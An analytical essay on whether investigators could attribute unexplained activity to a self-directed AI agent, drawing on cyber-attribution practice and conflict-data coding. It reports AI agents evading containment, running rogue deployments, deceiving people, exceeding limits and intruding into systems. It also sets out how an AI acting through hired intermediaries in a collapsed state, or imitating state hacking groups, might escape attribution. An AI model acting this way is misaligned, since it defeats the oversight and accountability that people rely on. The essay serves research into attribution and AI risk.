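# Whether outside monitors could recognize an AI system as the actor behind unexplained activity

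## Attribution, outside monitors and an AI that hires people

Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and on whose behalf. The term is used mostly in computer security, but sanctions inspectors, detectives and journalists do much the same work, for example when a cargo of weapons turns up in the wrong port. Investigators usually compare what they find with kinds of actor they already know, such as states, militias, criminal groups and scammers, and ask which of them had the means and a motive. This works well when the culprit belongs to a familiar kind, but an AI system that acted on nobody's orders and paid people to do what it could not do itself would not fit any of them.

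### Three questions about one act

An investigator has to find out which machines, accounts or people the act passed through, who operated them, and for whom. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, separates these questions with an invented case. An attacker gets into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, but a man named George has taken it over from a computer in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's leader is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service, who had mentioned over dinner that the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble.

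The machines are Karen's and the one in Greece. The operator, who carries out the operation step by step, is George. The principal, the party that decides on the operation and whose goals it serves, could be George himself, his gang or the Russian state, and Lin thinks one could also make a plausible case for China or Greece. Technical forensics can identify the machines and, with luck, help identify George. It cannot establish whom he acted for, which Lin treats as partly a legal and political judgment. How much an investigator needs to establish depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants the attack to stop needs to identify only the machines, but a government that wants to retaliate has to name a principal.

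*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the classic account of how investigators get from one question to the next, describes three levels of work. At the tactical level, analysts establish how the attack worked, including the way in, the code and the servers. At the operational level, they work out what kind of operation it was, including its overall design and the attacker's profile, and draw up competing hypotheses. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials decide who is responsible and why that party did it. The levels do not match Lin's questions exactly, since the question of who sat at the keyboard falls under both the operational and strategic levels. The work does not always proceed from the tactical level up, because an informant's tip or a political crisis may start it before anyone has opened a log file.

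Attribution becomes less certain at higher levels of analysis. Analysts can often tell from the traces alone how an intruder got in. To determine motive, they have to form and test hypotheses, and conclusions at the strategic level rest on a fair amount of assumption. Rid and Buchanan make an exception for some crime, because a wish for money is easier to recognize than a political aim. A finding that an AI acted for itself identifies the principal, so it belongs at the strategic level, where the evidence is thinnest.

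The goal, in their account, is to name an organization or a government, and investigators often get there by identifying an individual. Their example is a 2014 report by the security firm CrowdStrike on a group it called Putter Panda. A researcher there, Nathaniel Hartley, began with a handle, "cpyy", that kept turning up in coordinated breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Chen had put pictures online in a folder labeled "office", and Hartley used the military hats, buildings and equipment in them to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Analysts at some other leading firms were more skeptical of research into online personas, but it gave investigators a way to link a machine to an organization. An AI operator would leave much less evidence of this kind.

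### Tool, operator or principal

Even when the evidence shows that an AI was involved, the term "AI attack" can refer to any of three findings, which need to be distinguished because they differ in who did the work and who decided on it.

| Finding | Who carries out the steps | Who decides on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| A person used an AI as a tool | A person, with an AI's help on some steps | A person, group or government |
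| An AI was the operator for a human principal | An AI agent | A person, group or government |
| An AI was its own principal | An AI agent | The AI agent; no person ordered the operation |

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. A chatbot that polishes a fraudster's emails is only a tool. In the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, AI agents were the operator, because they carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The sponsor was probably the Chinese state, so the principal was human. The question here is whether outside investigators could ever establish that an AI was self-directed, meaning that it was its own principal. Proving that software chose every step would not be enough, because somebody may have told the software what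 to achieve.

The usual lists of cyber threat actors have no category for an AI system. The Canadian government sorts these actors into nation states, cybercriminals, hacktivists, terrorist groups, thrill seekers and insiders. IBM uses the same groups, as does Lohn (2025) in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn adds that the divisions are not crisp and that one organization can fit several, but all six groups consist of people. In the Hoover essay, Lin looks for "a specific human being pressing the keys", but the abstract of the journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often a human being", which leaves room for an operator that is not a person.

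A commentator in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. That is a fair criticism of the word, but the finding requires that no person ordered the operation, not that the machine has wishes or resentments. People still built the system, and someone may well be answerable for what it does.

The boundary is also sometimes blurred. Lin points out that in decentralized organizations a leader states an intent and leaves the execution to subordinates, who may do more than the leader wanted. A person who tells an AI agent to earn money and then stops watching it could end up in the leader's position.

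### Who is watching, and what they can see

An outside monitor is anyone who investigates without control of the territory or access to the actor's systems. Security firms, the most familiar kind, study intrusions into their customers' networks. They see malicious code, the servers behind it and the intruders' habits across many victims, but only where they have customers or sensors.

Open-source investigators such as Bellingcat work from material that anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, social media videos, ship and aircraft tracking, and leaked documents. They can often establish where and when something happened, and sometimes which unit or company took part. Conflict-data projects such as ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) turn news and local reports into databases that list each event's date, place, type and the parties involved. These databases are most useful for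 showing patterns across years and regions, but they mostly record violence and protest, so they would miss a run of odd purchases.

Blockchain analysts at firms such as Chainalysis and Elliptic use public ledgers to follow cryptocurrency between addresses. They can usually identify an address's owner only when the money reaches an exchange that verifies its customers' identities. UN expert panels monitor particular sanctions regimes for the Security Council. Their members interview witnesses, inspect seized goods and request records from governments, companies and banks. They cannot force anyone to answer, and countries not under UN sanctions have no such panel.

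Rid and Buchanan use "aperture", a term from intelligence work, for the range of sources investigators can bring to a case. A wide aperture matters most at the operational and strategic levels, and it is their main reason for thinking that states with capable intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even very capable private firms. They cite Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. American investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead imagery of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence led them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Outside monitors can now buy their own satellite images but cannot order wiretaps.

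### An employer reachable only online

Suppose that an AI agent runs on rented computers and people can reach it only online, by message, email or voice call. It needs physical work done in a collapsed state, a country whose government no longer controls most of its territory or provides working police, courts and registries, so it hires people and firms to do the work. A local trader leases a compound, a haulage firm brings crates to it, and a technician puts up a satellite dish. Monitors see the compound, the trucks and the dish. The intermediaries who did the work deal with a polite foreign client who pays on time, and they may have no idea who or what is paying them.

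Nobody has publicly reported an AI running an operation through hired people in a collapsed state, but some of the means to do so exist. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, advertises that AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, and it holds the payments in escrow. By its own count it has more than 787,000 profiles, which list over 100 countries. The tasks it suggests include inspecting a storefront, collecting a package and documenting an event. The jobs are usually short, according to *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), a report from the Argentine news site iProfesional. However, the number of profiles doesn't show how many jobs have been completed, and a brief errand in a working city is quite different from months of coordinated work in a country without a government.

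The choice of country matters because attribution depends so much on institutions. Lin follows the trail from the San Francisco computer, and nearly every step requires an institution's help. Investigators find an internet address on the attacked machine, and the authorities that assign addresses can show which internet provider it belongs to. Investigators can then subpoena the provider to identify the subscriber, if it has kept the logs. With a search warrant, they can examine Karen's computer, which points to Greece, where they may have to ask the local police for help. Lin also cites John Carlin, a former US assistant attorney general, who observed that "online" investigations mostly happen offline, as investigators physically examine servers, talk to users and demand companies' records.

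Ordinarily, a detective would question the haulage firm, a company register would show who owns the business that leased the compound, and a court could order a bank to disclose where the rent came from. None of this is available in a collapsed state. Monitors can still talk to the driver if they can reach him and he is willing, but they can check little of what he says against official records.

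Lin distinguishes between specifying an individual and identifying one. A fingerprint or a typing rhythm can show that the same person was behind two intrusions, but it gives a name only if a database already links it to one. By the same reasoning, monitors without such records might be able to show that one client hired people in two towns, but not who, or what, the client was.

Unexplained activity may also go uninvestigated. Rid and Buchanan observe that the effort put into attributing an incident often depends on how much damage it causes, and that a company or agency that sees no obvious harm may drop the matter. A leased compound harms nobody, and where several armed groups and smuggling networks are active, it has half a dozen ordinary explanations.

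The obstacle is mainly at the local end. The agent's own computers, and perhaps its payments, would depend on companies in countries with functioning courts. If one of those companies runs the AI model, it may hold provider records, meaning logs and account data that show what the agent did and who set it up. However, outside monitors have no power to demand these records.

### How seriously researchers take the possibility

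Researchers who study AI and cyber operations worry about systems they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. To qualify, an agent would have to plan and run attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision, as capably as about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to a million dollars to spend. It would also have to find its own computing power and money, coordinate its copies and evade shutdown.

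These researchers expect states and criminals to build such agents as tools. They treat loss of control as a separate danger, more speculative and possibly more serious. An agent might escape its operators because its goals were flawed, because an adversary had tampered with it, or because it interacted with other agents in unforeseen ways. It would then itself be a threat actor. They think early versions are unlikely to escape, since a runaway agent would have to sustain itself and stick to its objectives while various parties tried to stop it.

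In a fictional scenario set in 2029, a prototype belonging to US intelligence escapes during a test. Months later, security researchers notice a skilled new intruder. Western analysts assume it is the Chinese army until Chinese researchers report the same intruder in their own companies' networks. Intelligence analysts who know the prototype do recognize it. Although a story is not evidence, anyone who works from a list of known actors would naturally make the same mistake.

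They are concerned with software that affects the physical world through other software, such as a factory's control system. A more ordinary way for an AI to affect the physical world is to pay a truck driver. That need not involve breaking into anything, and without a break-in, security firms, the monitors with the most practice at attribution, might have nothing to examine.

A rough extrapolation from early 2026 put the arrival of the necessary abilities between late 2028 and 2030. It started from agents that succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a professional about six and a half hours, but that starting point quickly became outdated. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes in its *Progress Report* (2026) agents that finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check.

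METR also has the most direct evidence on whether agents could escape human control. For an assessment in early 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In June, METR wrote that it expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

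The details about early 2026 models give some reason to doubt that an agent could have run the operation in the collapsed state. Agents did significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries, and dealing with hired strangers for months would require at least strategic judgment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain power over the long term outside artificial scenarios.

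In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. By early September, Techdirt had counted three major incidents of agents evading containment. At the end of that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, addressed a Senate hearing on "rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covers OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and wider patterns across the industry.

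METR's reassuring result, that agents could not hide a sizeable deployment, depends on an investigator inside the company being able to read the agents' logs and switch off the machines. Monitors in a collapsed state would instead start with the people the agent had hired, and the result has little bearing on how far they would get.

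## Grouping incidents and matching them to known actors

Monitors who cannot read an actor's logs start with scattered incidents and must decide which belong together before they can ask who was responsible. An activity cluster is a set of incidents that analysts judge to be the work of one actor they have not yet named. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gives a simple example. A bank receives a phishing email with a malicious attachment. Another bank reports an infection by a file with the same hash, a string of characters computed from a file's contents and used to identify it. A blog post then connects that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. This is enough to form a cluster, although nobody yet knows who sent the email.

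Analysts usually group incidents that share infrastructure (an internet address, a domain name, or a server), use similar malicious code, have similar victims, or happen close together in time. Any of these links can be a coincidence, so Unit 42 has its analysts write down why they think it isn't.

### The Diamond Model

Many analysts sort such evidence using the Diamond Model. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each step of an attack as an event in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. The capability may be anything from custom malware to guessing passwords by hand. The infrastructure is whatever the attack travels through, such as servers, email accounts, or a USB stick that someone finds in a parking lot and plugs in. The adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim form the corners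 of a diamond, and analysts work along the lines between them. Malware on a victim's computer leads them to the server it contacts, and the server may lead them to other victims. Analysts give each feature its own confidence value and also record the event's time, phase of the attack, result and required resources.

The adversary corner is usually empty when analysts first write up an event. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish two roles that can fill it. The adversary operator is the person or group who conducts the intrusion. The adversary customer is whoever stands to benefit from it, and may be the same person. A well-funded customer might direct several operators, each with their own tools and servers, against one victim. Analysts who group incidents by tools would then count several separate actors, even though they all work for the same customer.

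The adversary customer is similar to a principal, but is the party that benefits from an operation rather than the one that decides on it. If a self-directed AI is behind the operation, analysts who ask who gained might wrongly settle on a bystander, such as a militia that benefited from the AI's spending.

An analyst could put an AI agent in the adversary corner without changing the diagram, even though the definition of the operator refers to people. The motive would be harder to specify. Caltagirone and colleagues assume that the adversary and victim always have a relationship based on the adversary's social or political needs, such as income, acceptance among hackers or national power. They also assume that there is a victim, but the leased compound in the collapsed state has none so far.

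The haulage firm fits the model's definition of "Type 2" infrastructure, which an intermediary controls, knowingly or not. Victims typically mistake this infrastructure for the adversary. The model's examples are hacked computers and malicious domains, but villagers who only meet the driver could make the same mistake.

To group events, analysts first state the question they want to answer, because features that help link events to the same malware author may not help link them to the same attacker. They then choose the features to compare and give each a weight of up to 1, based on its importance. Caltagirone and colleagues write this as a function, AGC(PR, FV, ET) → AGS, which takes a problem PR, a weighted list of features FV and a set ET of events and attack sequences, and returns a set of groups AGS. In their worked example, the analyst wants sequences that follow the same three-step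 process and share an internet address and a malware hash. From 17 events and sequences, the function forms three groups and leaves three items ungrouped. Analysts add new events as they arrive and occasionally have to redefine the groups.

Analysts can also add unrelated events to a group when two attackers use the same public tool or rent space from the same hosting company. The stray event then becomes part of the group's definition and leads analysts to add more unrelated events. Something like this happened with Winnti, a remote-access program that several groups have used since 2010. Analysts at first attributed the intrusions to a single "Winnti Group" and later found several groups behind them. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) attributes the mistake to inconsistent methods, dubious clustering and a lack of collaboration between security organizations.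 An AI model that thousands of customers rent is also a shared tool, so signs of the same model in two incidents would be weak grounds for grouping them.

### From a numbered cluster to a name

Unit 42 has published its thresholds for naming an actor. It normally requires at least two related events to form a cluster. Each cluster gets a label such as CL-UNK-0001, where the middle part gives the suspected motivation: UNK for unknown, STA for state, CRI for crime and MIX for a mixture of state and crime.

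To promote a cluster to a "temporary threat group", analysts must be confident that a single actor is behind it. They map the evidence onto the Diamond Model and usually watch the activity for at least six months. They look for particular commands, odd server configurations or code that seems to come from the same developer, because general resemblances are no longer enough. A drastic change in methods or targets counts against promotion, since it may mean there are two actors.

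Unit 42 names an actor only when it has high confidence, strong evidence from multiple reliable sources, and several tracked items at each corner of the diamond. A review board drawn from different research teams checks the findings. Analysts also grade each item of evidence with the Admiralty System, which rates the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. Unit 42 gives its own sensor data an A for reliability by default, but an internet address starts at 4 for credibility, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and soon change hands.

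Matching activity to a known actor can take years. Unit 42 described malware called Bookworm in 2015. In 2023, it assigned the 2015 activity to a cluster and linked it to a group named Stately Taurus, and in 2025 it completed the link between the group and the malware.

Two jobs for the same foreign client might be enough for analysts to group the collapsed-state operation's activity into a cluster. The six months of observation would be harder, because monitors have no customer's network there on which to watch the client at work. Naming the group would probably be impossible under these rules, because analysts must first determine its motivation and the labels cover only states, crime or both. A self-directed AI would therefore remain a numbered group with an unknown motive.

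The security firm Mandiant, now part of Google, gives early clusters the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", and publishes what it knows about them without waiting for a name. Its best-known case began in December 2020, when intruders were found to have tampered with updates to SolarWinds, a widely used network management program. Mandiant called the intruders UNC2452. *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) still used that label a year later. According to a note at the top of the article, Mandiant merged the cluster with APT29 in May 2022, about 17 months after the discovery. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient group, usually working for a state.) The US government had publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021, but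 Collier and Ronis explain that Mandiant's analysts verify such links themselves, from their own data.

Mandiant's labels also show how confident it is that activity is linked to a group. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* classes activity as a confirmed part of a group, a suspected part (high or moderate confidence) or a possible association (low confidence). Google kept the UNC prefix when it renamed its groups in July 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives each established group a two-word name. In the published sample, the second word stands for a country or for cybercrime: RELIC for Russia, CASTLE for China and COMET for cybercrime.

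The unnamed cluster is the most useful part of this system when the kind of actor is unfamiliar, because analysts can attribute ten incidents to the same actor with some confidence, and warn people about it, without deciding what sort of actor it is.

### The catalogue of methods

Once analysts have a cluster, they compare its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) with those of known groups. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as sending a malicious attachment, and a procedure is the exact form the technique takes, including the commands used. The standard reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from published threat reports. Its groups are also activity clusters, and MITRE cautions that one organization's group may only partly overlap with another's. The April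 2024 version had 152 groups, 794 pieces of software and 839 techniques and sub-techniques.

Analysts came to rely on TTPs because habits are harder to change than infrastructure. But *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that few groups have habits of their own. Only 34 percent of the groups in ATT&CK use even one technique that the catalogue records for no other group. The most common technique, getting a user to open a malicious file, appears in the entries of 79 groups, more than half. Software is more distinctive, since 73 percent of ATT&CK's groups have a program that no other group uses. In Malpedia, a malware database that covers 800 groups, the figure is only 24 percent. After Saha and colleagues combined both sources and added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the underlying reports, 64 percent of the groups still had nothing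 unique to them.

TTPs may still help identify an actor, because a combination of common techniques may be distinctive even when none of them is. Saha and colleagues attribute part of the problem to thin reporting on obscure groups. Thin reporting can also make a technique look unique until someone publishes a report on another group that uses it. In a passage quoted in *The Adversary's Taxonomy* (2025), Strom and colleagues at MITRE warned in 2020 against attributing activity by its ATT&CK techniques alone. They recommended using every part of the Diamond Model.

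### Clues that depend on a human attacker

Much of the evidence analysts use to link a cluster of incidents to a country exists because attackers are people, who sleep, take holidays, have a native language and sometimes forget to hide their names. Caltagirone and colleagues point out that analysts with enough timestamps can work out an adversary's pattern of life. In 2014, the security firm FireEye reported that APT28 had compiled over 96 percent of its malware on weekdays, and 89 percent between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone of Moscow and St. Petersburg. A pause over a national holiday can also suggest a country. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) rates time-zone evidence as only circumstantial, because attackers can easily fake it.

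Attackers leave traces of their language in code comments, file names and phishing emails, and computers also record keyboard settings. In its 2013 report on APT1, a Chinese military unit, Mandiant counted 1,905 remote sessions and found a Chinese keyboard layout in 97 percent of them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) lists language and cultural artifacts among the ordinary sources of attribution. It notes that one well-supported report takes weeks of work and that few analysts have both the technical skills and knowledge of the region and its languages.

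Mistakes that reveal a person's identity can be more useful than all of the above. Unit 42 looks for typos in code and commands, and for a developer's handle left in a file. The "cpyy" handle in the Putter Panda case was one such clue.

An AI agent has no working hours, native country or old personal forum accounts, and it can write to people in their own language. It may leave other signs specific to machines, but an analyst who finds none of the human ones could mistake the agent for a state, because the familiar explanation for their absence is a careful, professional intelligence service.

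In the collapsed state, human clues might still be present. A driver may keep local hours, and a technician may have a regional accent and a phone set to his own language. These clues are genuine, but they are evidence about the people who were hired. Monitors who attribute them to the employer would conclude that the operation is local.

### Four cases of the wrong kind of suspect

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a series of unclassified Defense Department computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and Pentagon officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Within about three weeks, investigators on the case, code-named Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions to teenagers instead. Agents used court orders to follow the connections back from provider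 to provider, and on February 25 the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. In March, Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, the 18-year-old who had been coaching them.

The opposite mistake happened in France. On April 8, 2015, attackers took the broadcaster TV5Monde's channels off the air and posted jihadist messages on its social media accounts under the name CyberCaliphate. The name was easy to believe three months after the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. In June, FireEye reported that the CyberCaliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses, a name server and a domain registrar with APT28, a group the firm had already connected to the Russian government. Private analysts thus made the link in two months by comparing the site's infrastructure with an existing cluster. The French government did not publicly blame the GRU, Russia's military intelligence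 service, until April 2025.

On October 21, 2016, traffic from hijacked cameras and video recorders overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of the day. A US presidential election was less than three weeks away, and many commentators suspected Russia or another state. The security firm Flashpoint argued within days that amateurs from a hacking forum were more likely, partly because the same infrastructure had also been used to attack a video game company. Analysts recognized the malware, Mirai, but its author had published the source code a few weeks earlier, so this ruled out few suspects. Confirmation came only in December 2020, when someone who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part. The intended target was Sony's PlayStation network, and Dyn's other customers lost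 service as a side effect.

Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, was a false flag, with evidence planted to make it look like someone else's work. Analysts soon found resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian code. The most convincing was a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into a program to record which versions of the tools built it. The block exactly matched one in malware from the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. A month after the attack, the security firm Kaspersky showed that the block was forged, because the rest of the program came from a newer version of the tools than the block recorded. By then, US officials had told The Washington Post that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible. The United States charged six GRU officers in October 2020.

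Investigators drew their first suspect from current events in three of these cases, and in Olympic Destroyer the attackers deliberately pointed them to one. In all four, investigators mistook one known kind of actor for another, which made the mistakes easier to correct. FireEye could link the TV5Monde attack to APT28 because it had tracked APT28 for years, but the first operation by a self-directed AI would have no earlier cluster to match. The Solar Sunrise and Dyn investigations led to people whom the police could question. Other similar mistakes may remain uncorrected, and these cases can't be used to estimate how many.

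### An AI with the profiles of five state groups

Comparing TTPs becomes less reliable still if software can reproduce them on request. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested this in June 2026 by having one AI model play five state groups: APT28 and APT44 (both GRU), APT29 (SVR), the Chinese group APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group.

The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For each group, the researchers used its ATT&CK page to write a profile of several thousand tokens covering its history, operating style and preferred techniques, including example commands. The rest of the instructions stayed the same on a given network, so any difference in behavior between the five had to come from the profile or from chance. A person supplied the starting point and the goals, and the agents then worked without human help for about five and a half hours.

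They attacked two simulated networks. One belonged to a company and had about 20 computers, several of which still used their default passwords. The other, a military exercise, had about 15 computers belonging to a hospital and a government agency, behind separate firewalls. An AI defender got a 30-minute head start in every run. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. Each of the five profiles faced both defenders on both networks, for a total of 20 runs.

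All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise. On the military network, runs ended in a successful defense or a stalemate, although one attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had finished. The network's layout determined the outcome, regardless of the profile or the defending model.

For the company network, Balassone and colleagues then calculated what share of the techniques they observed under each profile was in that group's official ATT&CK entry.

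| Assigned profile | Computers taken over (Opus 4.6 defending) | Computers taken over (alias2-mini defending) | Observed techniques found in the group's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

They also found that the five were much alike. The attackers all started by scanning the network, looking for services and trying passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the program that the defenders used to manage their own machines, and sent commands through it, which none of the profiles mentions. Balassone and colleagues conclude that AI undermines attribution based on TTPs and that anyone with access to a model could imitate a state group well enough for analysts to mistake it for the real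 one.

The experiment did not test the second part of this conclusion, because no human analysts were given the logs and asked who was responsible. Analysts also rely on more than a list of techniques, and much of that other evidence was missing. The agents wrote no custom malware, did not encrypt their control channels and did not try to destroy forensic evidence, although several of the real groups are known for doing these things.

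The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because they measure how much of the agents' activity appears in the group's entry but not how much of the entry the agents carried out. The runs covered only 4 to 34 percent of the techniques that each group is known for and that the networks allowed. Balassone and colleagues describe the footprints as having little resemblance to the assigned profiles and as "too generic" to tell the groups apart. Their data support this conclusion better than they support a claim of successful impersonation.

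A 71 percent match with APT28 means little without knowing how well the same runs match other groups. *Synthetic APTs* does not report this, but the technique lists in its appendix give a partial answer. The agents used fourteen techniques under all five profiles that are also on all five groups' lists. These include running PowerShell commands, copying a Windows network's password database and moving between machines over SSH, a standard remote login tool. Since each profile produced 38 to 45 techniques, about a third of the techniques under any profile would match any of the five groups. The overlap is larger for some pairs. About two dozen of the techniques used under the APT28 profile are also on APT29's list, so the APT28 runs would match APT29 at roughly 50 percent or more. For comparison, the Lazarus runs matched Lazarus itself at only 55 percent.

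Even the techniques that *Synthetic APTs* presents as distinctive appeared under other profiles. The paper associates APT28 with "pass the hash", a way of logging in with a stolen password hash, but the APT41, APT44 and Lazarus agents also used it. It associates APT29 with copying passwords by posing as a domain controller, but the APT44 agent did this too.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, and another works for the company that supplied the networks. They declare no competing interests, but Alias Robotics has an obvious commercial interest in agents that look formidable. They acknowledge that all the main runs used one attacking model and one agent framework, so the sameness might be specific to Opus 4.6. A preliminary trial with an independently developed framework did reproduce recognizable signatures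 for APT28 and APT29, which is some evidence for imitation.

The generic footprint is probably the more relevant result for a self-directed AI, because nobody would have given it a group to imitate. If it broke into a system, its activity would moderately resemble that of many groups. A careful analyst would leave such a cluster unnamed, but an automated matching system may not be able to. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a set of AI agents that read threat evidence and name an actor, with a written justification. It defines the answer as A ∈ 𝒜, where 𝒜 is the set of known threat actors, so an intruder from outside that set would still be given a known group's name, along with a fluent explanation of why it fits.

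## Listing the suspects and weighing the evidence

When a cluster of incidents matches no known group, investigators can still ask what kind of actor is behind it, usually by choosing from an existing list of types. If the actor's type isn't on the list, they have to file it as something else or as unknown.

### Three lists of actor types

Microsoft sorts the attackers it tracks into five groups. ACLED assigns every party in its conflict database to one of eight types. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that records deaths in organized violence, recognizes three kinds of organized actor.

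| List | Actor types | Where an unidentified actor goes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nation-state actors, financially motivated actors, private-sector offensive actors, influence operations, groups in development | A temporary "Storm" number |
| ACLED | State forces, rebel groups, political militias, identity militias, rioters, protesters, civilians, external or other forces | "Unidentified Armed Group", usually typed as a political militia |
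| UCDP | Governments, formally organized groups, informally organized groups | A placeholder code, or the most probable known parties |

None of the three has a type for an AI. Microsoft's nation-state actors work for a government program, and its financially motivated ones take direction from a criminal organization or person. Private-sector offensive actors are companies that sell cyberweapons, and influence operations serve the interests of a group or nation. The "groups in development" label is temporary. An unknown cluster keeps its Storm number until analysts have high confidence in the actor's origin or identity, when they rename it or merge it with an existing group. Microsoft's *Threat actors* cites Storm-1789, which became Moonstone Sleet ("Sleet" stands for North Korea).

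The public list still has 50 entries under Storm numbers, and about half already have a country or motive listed. If a self-directed AI stole money to pay for its computers, analysts might well class the thief as financially motivated. However, one entry, CovertNetwork-1658, has the type "covert network", which is not among the five groups, so Microsoft can evidently add a type when it needs one.

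ACLED classifies actors by their goals and structure, which nobody can observe in an unidentified group. It still classifies unidentified armed groups as political militias, unless they appear to be soldiers or an ethnic or communal militia. It reasons that such groups often work like political militias, since elites can use them anonymously. If unknown gunmen guarded the leased compound in the collapsed state and fired on a passing patrol, they would enter the database as a political militia. That is a fair guess about the gunmen, but it also implies something about who is behind them. Researchers could still find the event by searching for "Unidentified Armed Group", but those who only count events by type would see another militia attack.

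UCDP's definitions exclude an AI more explicitly. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines a formally organized group as a non-governmental "group of people" that has announced a name and uses armed force. An informally organized group has no announced name. The *UCDP Actor Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) adds that every non-state actor consists of several individuals with some organizational structure. It is debatable whether a few hundred copies of an AI agent are "several individuals", but the rule was clearly not written with them in mind.

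UCDP also publishes provisional monthly data, and the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) explains how coders handle unclear cases. If they lack credible information about an actor's identity, they enter "XXX" and a number for the country. If several pairs of opponents are fighting in an area and coders can't tell which pair was involved, they flag the event but may still assign it to the most probable pair. Some provisional events never reach the annual dataset, and those that do are marked "Clear", so they no longer carry the flag. Deaths caused by an unfamiliar actor could therefore be left out of the annual dataset or attributed to a familiar actor.

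The compound itself would probably appear in neither database. UCDP records only events with at least one death, and ACLED records a new base only if an organized armed group sets it up.

### Sysdig's "agentic threat actor"

The cloud security firm Sysdig has introduced a category, "agentic threat actor", for attacks that AI agents carry out. Clark (2026) used the label in early June in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*. In July, Morin (2026) defined it in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* as "an operator whose attack capability is delivered by an AI agent".

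In this definition, the "operator" is whoever uses the agent, and the agent is the capability. On the Diamond Model, the AI would go in the capability corner, and the adversary corner would still need a person or group. Morin writes that an operator can now "send an agent" to carry out an attack that used to require expertise. Elsewhere in the same article, however, Sysdig's researchers catch an agentic threat actor "escaping a container" (a closed-off environment for running software), and there the term seems to mean the agent itself.

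Sysdig's best-known example is JADEPUFFER, which it calls the first documented case of agentic ransomware. The agent got in through a year-old flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched for passwords and keys. It then reached a production database server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries and left a ransom demand with a Bitcoin address. Morin says that AI drove the operation from end to end, but that a human chose the target. *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the agent did not accomplish every step. The case is evidence of an AI carrying out an attack on a person's behalf.

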